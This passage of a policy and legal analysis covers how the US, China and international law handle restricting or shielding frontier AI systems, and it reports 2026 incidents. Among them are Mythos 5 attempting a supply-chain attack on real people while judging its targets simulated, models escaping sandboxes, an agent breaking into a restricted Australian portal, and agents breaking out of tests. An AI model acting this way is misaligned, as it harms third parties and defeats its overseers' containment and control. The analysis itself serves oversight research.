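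After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this period as joint work to "analyze and approve" Fable. In his letter to Anthropic, described in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, he also wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for releasing these and future models. The White House separately asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the government picking the customers."

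The directive is the best evidence that a government will sometimes restrict a system it considers strategically important. Officials acted against Fable, one of the most capable models in the country, because of a disputed report, and the company lost its newest products for more than two weeks. But the officials feared what people might do with the system, and none had accused Fable of pursuing goals of its own. The directive also worked by excluding foreigners, so while it lasted, an expert from B could not lawfully have tested Fable without an American licence.

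### The xAI turbines

Three days after the Fable directive, the Justice Department invoked security to protect a developer from enforcement in an air-pollution case. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI in April over a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies the Colossus 2 data centre across the state line in Memphis. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* cites the NAACP's figure of 27 turbines without a permit, which could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By mid-May there were 57 turbines. The plaintiffs asked the court to shut the plant until xAI had permits and pollution controls, and to impose fines.

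On 15 June the department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. Its lawyers argued that the data centre was critical to the economy and the military, and that enforcing federal law was up to the government, not private groups. They filed a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He said that xAI's model Grok was one of only four frontier models able to support national-security work on classified networks, and that it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the campaign against Iran. Mississippi's governor wrote to the court in support, and the state's regulator had decided that the temporary turbines needed no permit.

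The plaintiffs rejected the security argument altogether. Laura Thoms, an Earthjustice lawyer representing them, called the motion a "desperate attempt to protect wealthy tech companies", as quoted in the Associated Press' *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled against the government, finding that the Clean Air Act allows it to join such a suit but not to end one. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that she called the security rationale irrelevant to the motion. She wrote that Congress had let officials block a citizens' suit only by bringing and diligently pursuing their own enforcement case, and the Environmental Protection Agency had brought none. Four days later the government filed a new claim in the same case, asking her to declare that the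 suit cannot proceed over its objection. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether to stop the turbines in the meantime.

The case falls well outside the definition of shielding, because no foreign state was involved and nobody alleged that Grok was misaligned. But the government's argument could be used against B and C with few changes. The argument is that when an outsider wants to enforce an ordinary rule that would interrupt a system the military uses, the executive alone should decide whether anyone enforces it. Stanley's declaration also shows how loose the link between the rule and the harm can be. He described what Grok had already done in the strikes, but warned only that limits on power or spare computing capacity "could" impair its later use. Brown could set this aside because a statute gave the NAACP a right to sue, but B and C would have no such statute.

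### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their tests, the administration was starting to treat model behaviour as a problem. In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump called morally binding. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's report of Trump's announcement, it is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America leading the world in "super intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

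The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting or inadequate correction of incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its subjects. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules.

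The Justice Department then set up a counterpart task force. According to the National Law Review, its founding memorandum is about keeping American leadership "safeguarded against compromise", chiefly against misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation involving AI or bring charges. This would give a central office the chance to object before a case against a developer begins, but not a veto.

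On 3 December, officials met the companies to discuss the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines they settled on. By 31 December, the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they will monitor the alignment of their models to keep them from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

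That is much closer to the complaint B and C would bring than anything in Executive Order 14409. But the arrangement relies on developers to monitor themselves and hire their own auditors, and the accord carries no legal penalty. The 120 days end in February 2027, so in December 2026 the Force had a reporting channel and a timetable but no rule allowing it to stop a system.

### China's policy of development and control

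The Chinese government tied AI to national power early, and has always paired that aim with control. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan describes AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and sets the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also commits the government to development that is "safe, reliable and controllable". It calls for research into AI's effects on national security and the protection of secrets, and for a system to monitor risks and warn of them early.

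China's wider security doctrine is the "holistic" concept of national security, which Xi Jinping set out in 2014. It extends security beyond territory and armies to the economy, culture, technology and many other fields, and its foundation is political security, above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Later official lists include AI as a separate field of security. Under a concept this broad, a model that threatens political stability is itself a security problem, so officials can restrict a suspect Chinese model, even a successful one, without departing from security policy. They can also classify almost any information about that model as a security matter when a foreigner asks for it.

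China's rules on generative AI restrict developers much more directly than anything in the American orders. Besides the content control, security assessments and algorithm registration that Abiri describes, the Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of services to the public to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

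However, the Measures do not apply to research and development, or to systems that a company uses internally without offering them to the Chinese public. They would mostly not cover an episode like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. They also mainly regulate content, and a model could answer every question about politics acceptably while hiding its actions from the engineers who run it.

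The national emergency response plan that the Party and the State Council issued in 2025 includes AI security among the risks for which authorities should prepare. In April of that year, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that China needed technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response for AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides in a single article for both state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and stronger risk monitoring and security supervision. These general instructions give officials a reason to act in an emergency, but they don't specify which behaviour by a model would count as one.

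Foreign experts looking for a Chinese counterpart would probably start with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes founded in 2025. It represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. It can discuss test methods with foreign experts, but it is not a regulator. It cannot compel a Chinese company to open its records, and it has no power to admit foreigners to a data centre.

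Foreign inspectors who gained access to a Chinese AI company would face several laws. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology and requires official approval before foreigners can see classified material. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, obtaining documents or data that bear on national security can count as espionage even if they are unclassified. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official permission. A foreign technical institute might argue that it is neither, but a Chinese engineer deciding whether to hand over a log would be unwise to rely on that argument. The government can approve an inspection, but it would be very risky for a company to cooperate before it has done so.

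Chinese officials have also spoken plainly about losing control of AI. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control. A safety framework published in 2024 by a Chinese standards committee described the possibility that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Neither version is legally binding. In 2026 Xi and Trump agreed that AI safety measures were necessary, according to iDNES.cz, in talks that also led to a dialogue between the two countries.

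In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often describes home-grown technology under China's own command, so it can mean control by China rather than by a foreign supplier. Zeng argues that Beijing uses security language partly to mobilise its own officials and companies, which is another reason not to read every such phrase as a fear of misaligned AI. The 2024 framework is stronger evidence of that fear because it discusses AI seizing power, which an official who wanted only to rally industry would hardly need to mention.

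### Shutdowns, inspectors and loss of control compared

Published rules let a Chinese regulator order a public AI service to stop, and no company could realistically defy the Party leadership above the regulator. The American government has no comparable general power. It stopped Fable with export controls, which formally reached only foreign users, and it limited GPT-5.6 by asking. For systems in military use, the June memorandum moves the power to disable them from developers to the government. American courts can also intervene. Anthropic won its case in California, and Judge Brown refused to let the Justice Department end the suit against xAI. In principle, a judge could order a stop that the executive opposes or overturn one it has imposed, and neither is a realistic prospect in China.

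The two countries also differ in who can admit a foreign inspector. An American developer can invite foreign testers, and AISI has worked on that basis. The Fable directive showed how quickly the Commerce Department can block such access, and Conner's question about the secret framework suggests that it may already be more limited than it appears. In China, the state would have to issue the invitation or at least approve it. B and C could therefore seek access to an American system through either the company or the government, but to a Chinese system only through the state. The company route matters less if the American government objects, because the government can overrule the company.

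The Chinese texts are more explicit than the American ones in treating loss of control as a security threat. American officials came closest to doing so in Biden's memorandum, which Trump replaced, and in the accord's milestones of December 2026. iDNES.cz reports that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and maintains that nobody can hold back its development. Yet it was the American government that took a frontier system out of use in 2026. The wording of a government's documents seems to be a poor guide to how readily it will act, at least over a period this short.

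Security policy has restrained domestic AI systems more often than it has protected them. Of the American actions in 2026 aimed at a particular developer or model, the ban on Claude in defence work, the directive on Fable and Mythos, and the request about GPT-5.6 all limited who could use the models. Only the xAI intervention defended a system against enforcement, and it has not succeeded. China's published rules also restrain far more than they protect, but this evidence is less reliable because a Chinese agency could quietly excuse a favoured company and leave little public trace.

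Both governments acted for their own reasons and kept control of the decisions, and several of the measures made their systems harder for foreigners to examine. The record is consistent with each being willing to shut down its own systems but not to let anyone else decide when, so it does not show that either would accept restraint at another state's request.

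## The legal grounds on which a state can refuse

State A can usually refuse B and C without citing any legal exception. A state has no general duty to let foreign officials examine a company on its territory, and no known treaty in force gives one country the right to inspect another's frontier systems. A needs a legal ground to refuse only where it already owes some duty, perhaps under a trade agreement or under the customary rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm its neighbours.

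Where A does owe a duty, it may be able to rely on a *national-security exception*, a clause that frees a state from a duty if the state invokes its security. These clauses work at different stages of a dispute. An exclusion from scope removes security matters from a treaty, so A never owed B a duty on them. A right of refusal lets A refuse a particular inspection while the treaty stays in force. A defence applies after A has done something the treaty would normally forbid and B has complained.

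### Exclusions from a treaty's scope

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving B and C the powers they want. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, have independent experts test the model, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The Act covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If B is a member state, its regulators can ask the AI Office to investigate. But if A is outside the EU, the Office can at most remove the system from the European market and cannot enter a data centre in A.

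Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act where companies or governments supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. According to the Act's preamble, a developer that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the military use itself stays outside it. A's defence ministry therefore couldn't remove a commercial product from the AI Office's oversight just by adopting it, but it could do so by having the product withdrawn from civilian sale.

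The same article preserves the member states' own powers over national security, which does not help a host state outside the EU. The exclusion covers only "AI systems", whereas nearby paragraphs about research exclude "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer for B might therefore argue that the developer's duties for the underlying model apply even when every system built on it is military. The EU left the exclusion unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, as the amended text in EU AI Act's *Article 2 Scope* shows. According to an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law, so a future ruling could narrow it.

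A developer may not need the security exclusion, because under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was still at that stage. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an escaped agent well.

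The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up an AI convention with a much looser exclusion. Under Article 3(2) of the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A commercial system that also defends government networks could plausibly meet that test. The exclusion is granted on the understanding that such activities will respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence without even that condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and warns that unclear limits on the convention's scope make the law less predictable.

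A would escape a fairly modest duty by invoking Article 3(2). The convention requires its parties to exchange useful information about AI risks, including those found in research, but only "as appropriate". It does not provide for inspectors. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. In September 2026 the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures and named the EU as the first party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the United States as having signed but not ratified, and does not list China.

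### Rights to refuse an inspection

Arms-control law is a more useful guide to how a future AI inspection treaty might work, because it already provides for foreign inspectors. In 1967 President Johnson promised to open American nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to persuade countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections themselves. He excluded activities "with direct national security significance". The Additional Protocol that the United States signed with the IAEA in 1998 uses the same words. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it, the United States accepts inspection except where it would give the IAEA access to such activities, or to places and information associated with them.

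This clause is formally an exclusion from scope, but it works much like a right of refusal because it applies site by site. Inspectors may visit a civilian reactor but have no access to a weapons laboratory. Before the government gave the agency its list of sites, the President certified to Congress that every department with a security interest in a listed site had examined it. Congress gave its own reading of the clause in *22 USC 8101*, finding that American participation was "completely voluntary" and that the country would allow no inspection of anything directly significant to its security.

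Copying this clause into an AI treaty could defeat the treaty's purpose. Nuclear power stations and weapons laboratories are mostly separate places, so the United States can open the power stations to inspection while keeping the laboratories closed. But the army and the public may use the same AI model in the same data centre. If A's officials decided that every model on a classified network had "direct national security significance", they would exclude the most capable systems, which B and C would most want to examine.

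The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a stronger duty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, and the accused member must admit the inspectors, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it gave the President a power that the convention does not contain. Under the U.S. Code, he may deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". A possible threat is enough, and the only stated limit is that his decision must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons.

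Congress also gave the government less obvious ways to obstruct. If a site's owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, officials must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a precise description of what the inspectors will search. B and C have only the traces of an intrusion in their own networks, which might not be enough evidence for a comparable warrant. The President can also object to an individual inspector on grounds that include a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and no court may review that objection.

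A state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so the President could lawfully refuse a challenge inspection under US law and still put the United States in breach of the convention. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the convention's supporters believed that blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of its basic premises and that similar laws in other countries would weaken the convention. The President's power to refuse is untested, since no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

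A can also keep inspectors out through export controls, without any inspection treaty. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it happens inside the United States. "Release" includes letting the foreigner inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology. If the Commerce Department controls a model, an engineer from B who wants to examine it in California may need a licence, which the department can decline to issue. The Fable 5 directive went further by covering foreigners everywhere, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that even government users in allied countries lost access without warning. (A licence can also carry conditions, so A could use the same rule to admit inspectors on its own terms.)

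Export controls can do little about a model that is already abroad. Anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model, so foreign testers can study it in their own countries. But the download does not include the developer's logs of what other copies did. Those logs stay in state A, where a law such as China's Data Security Law can prevent the company from giving them to a foreign court.

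### Security as a defence

The best-known security defence is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods. It allows a member to withhold any information if the member considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

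A could refuse an inspector without relying on this article, since GATT does not oblige it to admit one, but it would need the article to defend retaliation against B. If A stopped selling chips to B until B dropped its complaint, for example, B could challenge that as an unlawful restriction on exports, and A would plead security. B could also plead security if it banned equipment from A. The WTO's agreement on services contains a similar exception, which B could invoke if it barred A's AI system from its market.

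General international law also has a defence called *necessity*, which can excuse the breach of almost any duty. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out its conditions in 2001. The state must have had no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and its action must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states it owed the duty to. A would struggle to meet these conditions. Losing a technological lead over several months is hardly an imminent peril, and A could protect most of its secrets by limiting what inspectors see. In *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected Hungary's necessity defence for breaching a dam treaty, partly because the environmental dangers it feared were uncertain and distant. The court added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

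### Who judges the claim

Article XXI gives the member more freedom to judge, because it refers to what the member itself "considers necessary". For decades it was unclear whether anyone could review that judgement. A WTO panel ruled on the question in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Central Asia. Russia said the panel had no power to examine a security claim. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the decision belonged to the invoking state alone.

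The panel disagreed because it read "which it considers" as covering the need for the action but not the circumstances listed after it. A panel can therefore decide, as a question of fact, whether an emergency exists. A state can largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough to show that they are genuine. Its action must also be one that could plausibly protect them. Russia passed this test. Its explanation was thin, but the panel found it sufficient because the conflict with Ukraine was so serious.

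Later panels rejected some security claims. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia, which had cut all ties with Qatar, had security reasons for keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel saw no connection between those reasons and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 several panels rejected American security claims, including one defending tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no emergency grave enough to qualify. The United States answered that it had held for more than 70 years that the WTO could not review national security. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. The rulings are therefore not binding.

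Under these rulings, A could not justify withholding chips in retaliation simply by calling its rivalry with B an emergency. It might have a stronger case if it argued that the chips would supply B's armed forces. Its strongest protection is probably the separate rule on information, which requires neither an emergency nor a military connection. The panel in the Russian case did not apply that rule, so its ruling does not settle how far a state could use the rule to withhold an AI company's test records.

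A case from outside trade law is a closer parallel to B's request for logs. Djibouti asked France for the file of a criminal investigation, under a treaty that let either state refuse if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. France refused because the file contained intelligence documents. In 2008 the ICJ held that France had wide discretion but had to use it in good faith. The court accepted the security reason and found France in breach only for failing to explain the refusal to Djibouti as the treaty required. Djibouti received a declaration of the breach but not the file. So even if B had a similar treaty with A, it might win an explanation and still not see the records.

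B might not even get that far, because the ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the court's general jurisdiction, with reservations. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it.

The Security Council can bypass consent by ordering a state to admit inspectors, but such an order needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. If A is the United States or China, it can veto the order. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, not from votes on the binding measures B and C would need, and members have often ignored the rule. After a veto, the General Assembly meets to debate it. The Assembly could also ask the ICJ for an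 advisory opinion, which A would be free to disregard.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The main legal argument for B and C starts from the harm they have suffered. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned fumes from a private smelter in Canada that had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or allow others to use it, in a way that causes such damage in another country. It limited this rule to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing evidence". It held Canada responsible for the company's conduct. It let the smelter keep operating but required it to measure the weather and its fumes and to limit its emissions accordingly.

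In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Although nobody had proved who laid the mines, the court concluded that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the channel so closely, and that it should have warned approaching ships.

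The court's treatment of evidence would help B and C. The court said that a victim often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it should be allowed to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. If A keeps the logs and refuses access, a court could therefore give more weight to the traces in B's networks. But B may not break in to collect better proof. After the explosions, Britain swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence, and the court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

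States disagree about how the duty applies to computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on two voluntary norms. States should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. They should also respond to appropriate requests to stop malicious activity coming from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers, treats "due diligence" in preventing serious cyber harm as binding law, and France and Germany, among others, have taken a similar view. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support such a general legal duty.

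Due diligence requires only reasonable effort to prevent harm, so A would not be in breach merely because an AI system on its territory attacked B. A would have to know, or perhaps have good reason to know, about the attacks and fail to do what it reasonably could. It can hardly plead ignorance once B's complaint has given it credible records of them. However, A could meet the duty by sending its own testers and restricting the system, so the duty gives B a much better claim to have the attacks stopped than to have its experts admitted.

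The International Law Commission's draft articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, would help B somewhat more. They describe how a state hosting a hazardous activity should deal with a neighbour at risk, though they are not a treaty. The host may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. During consultations, the neighbour can ask the host to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from a misaligned system. But they apply only to harm through "physical consequences", so they might cover an AI system that shuts down a power station but probably not one that copies private code.

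### State A and the gaps in the law

B and C could reply that many of the exceptions A invokes apply only to the treaty that contains them. Article XXI of GATT, for example, begins "Nothing in this Agreement", so it excuses A from duties under GATT but not from the customary duty to prevent harm. To excuse a breach of that duty, A would need a separate defence such as necessity, which has much stricter conditions. A could probably refuse foreign inspectors lawfully if it stopped the intrusions and gave B a summary of its findings. If the intrusions continued and A neither investigated nor restricted the system, its legal position would be weak despite a genuine security interest in secrecy.

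That conclusion depends on the old rules covering an AI system that acts without instructions, and no international court is known to have decided whether they do. The rules deal with the conduct of states, companies and people. One way to apply them is to treat the AI system as a dangerous machine and ask whether its operators took enough care, much as with the smelter. Woodward and Rogoyski's reading of the Hugging Face intrusion would support this approach, because they blame people for disabling safeguards and failing to isolate the test, and reject talk of models going "rogue". A court could then assess the developer's precautions and A's supervision without deciding what the system intended.

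The approach is harder to apply if the developer took every precaution known at the time and the system still deceived it. A could say that nobody knowingly allowed anything. B could reply that A knew such systems sometimes deceive their operators and let the company run one anyway. Existing cases do not settle how much a government must know about a system's goals before it has a duty to act, or whether a test result counts when no one has yet been harmed.

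If A's army ran the system, B could argue that the intrusions were A's own acts, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. B would then no longer have to show that A had failed to supervise a private company. A might reply that no soldier ordered or foresaw the intrusions, but no court has yet considered that argument for an autonomous system. Putting the system under military control would strengthen A's grounds for keeping inspectors out, but it would also risk making A directly responsible for whatever the system did abroad.

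## How governments answered foreign requests and complaints in 2026

In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold their new models from a British government laboratory. By mid-October the White House had relented. Of the year's well-known disputes over AI, this one looks most like State B asking to inspect a system in State A. In the other disputes, Australia had suffered a breach, the European Union had new powers over developers, and Britain wanted worldwide rules.

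### The dispute over British testing

The laboratory was the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. It has no legal right to examine models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access before release. In spring 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The British government has put £360 million into AISI, while CAISI, its American counterpart, was to receive about $10 million for the year. The £360 million doesn't appear to be an annual figure, but AISI is clearly the larger body.

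AISI also had first-hand evidence against one of Anthropic's models. In July, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and published their results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The AISI researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the system thought nobody was real, a belief that a host government would be tempted to cite as an excuse. They found similar results in models from other developers.

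Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company said that only a set of American organisations had the model. It also said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

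A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried. According to Mint, a senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy".

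The security reason is plausible. A model that excels at finding software flaws endangers any network whose owners have not yet repaired those flaws, and the American government might well want to repair its own networks first. Wanting to go first doesn't imply that anyone had a fault to hide.

The claim of a settled policy is harder to assess. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, points out that the June executive order already envisaged an American preview before any other partner received a model. Axios reported that the same White House office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy let Britain test models once the Americans had finished, or it was less uniform than the official claimed.

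It is also uncertain whether Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back because of the request. Politico said only that the company appeared to have gone along with it, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. But Anthropic says it is coordinating wider access with the government, so it is probably not acting alone.

Mythos 5.1, which AISI missed, was worth examining because it escaped containment in Anthropic's tests about seven times as often as its successor, Mythos 5.2. In November Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos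 5.2. These are Anthropic's own numbers, and a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping, so they don't show how often the models would break out in ordinary work.

The dispute comes fairly close to meeting the four conditions of shielding. AISI, a state body, wanted to inspect American systems, and the American government obstructed it, citing security. The government only made a request to the companies, but they had good reason to treat it almost as an order, because three months earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market.

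The case does not meet the condition about evidence. AISI's findings concerned Mythos 5, and AISI routinely tests leading models whether or not it has a complaint about them. The case would have qualified if Britain had sent Washington the records from July, asked on that basis to examine Mythos 5.1, and received the same answer.

Even then, the White House would have shielded the model only from inspection and only temporarily, since it intended to test the models itself and then let partners have them. Proving that it was protecting a system it knew to be misaligned would require showing that American testers had found the problem and that officials kept AISI away because of it. Nothing in the reports of the dispute suggests this. The delay could still do harm if a company released a model before outsiders had examined it, but the government would not yet have had to decide how to respond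 to a bad result.

### Why Washington gave way

The Telegraph reported on 11 October, less than three weeks after Politico's story, that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters could not immediately get comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI would have access to the most powerful models before release. He said it was already testing the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

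That example proves little, because the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Later events are better evidence. AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November. On 1 December it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had solved AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI ran the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks. Both companies were therefore giving AISI more access than an ordinary customer would get.

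The explanation for the reversal comes almost entirely from the British side. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted him mentioning a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and talks at the UN General Assembly. A minister has an obvious interest in presenting the outcome as a diplomatic success. Ministers claimed to have retained AISI's access to models beyond Mythos 5.1, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that they had never confirmed losing it.

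The Americans may have had their own reasons, since AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and its tests cost the US government nothing. Reuters saw the change as part of a softer American approach to international work on AI safety, and noted that Trump's new task force had just told developers to report security incidents. American agencies may also simply have finished their review. No American account of the decision is available, so it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered.

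If British pressure did work, it worked under favourable conditions. Britain is a close ally with no major AI developer of its own, and its request was modest. AISI wanted access to test the models, which did not require the companies to switch anything off or give up any customers. A three-month suspension of Mythos would have deprived Anthropic of revenue and the American government of a tool it valued, and the dispute gives little indication of how Washington would have responded to a request for one.

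Britain also has no guarantee that its access will last. Asked about this, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI's voluntary agreements are with the companies, and the White House could interrupt them with a phone call. The University of Surrey had drawn a similar lesson from the June export controls when it announced a paper that advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

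### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics got into files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026). Narayan gave more detail in October, in remarks quoted in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. He said the agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines, reached a website that restricted what it could see, and "found another way in" without being asked to.

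The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in late September, during the week of the UN General Assembly and about three months after it happened. Bloomberg called it one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own initiative. The damage seems to have been small. The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes the files as "private data", but it also repeats the assurance about medical records, so "private" presumably means that the files were not public.

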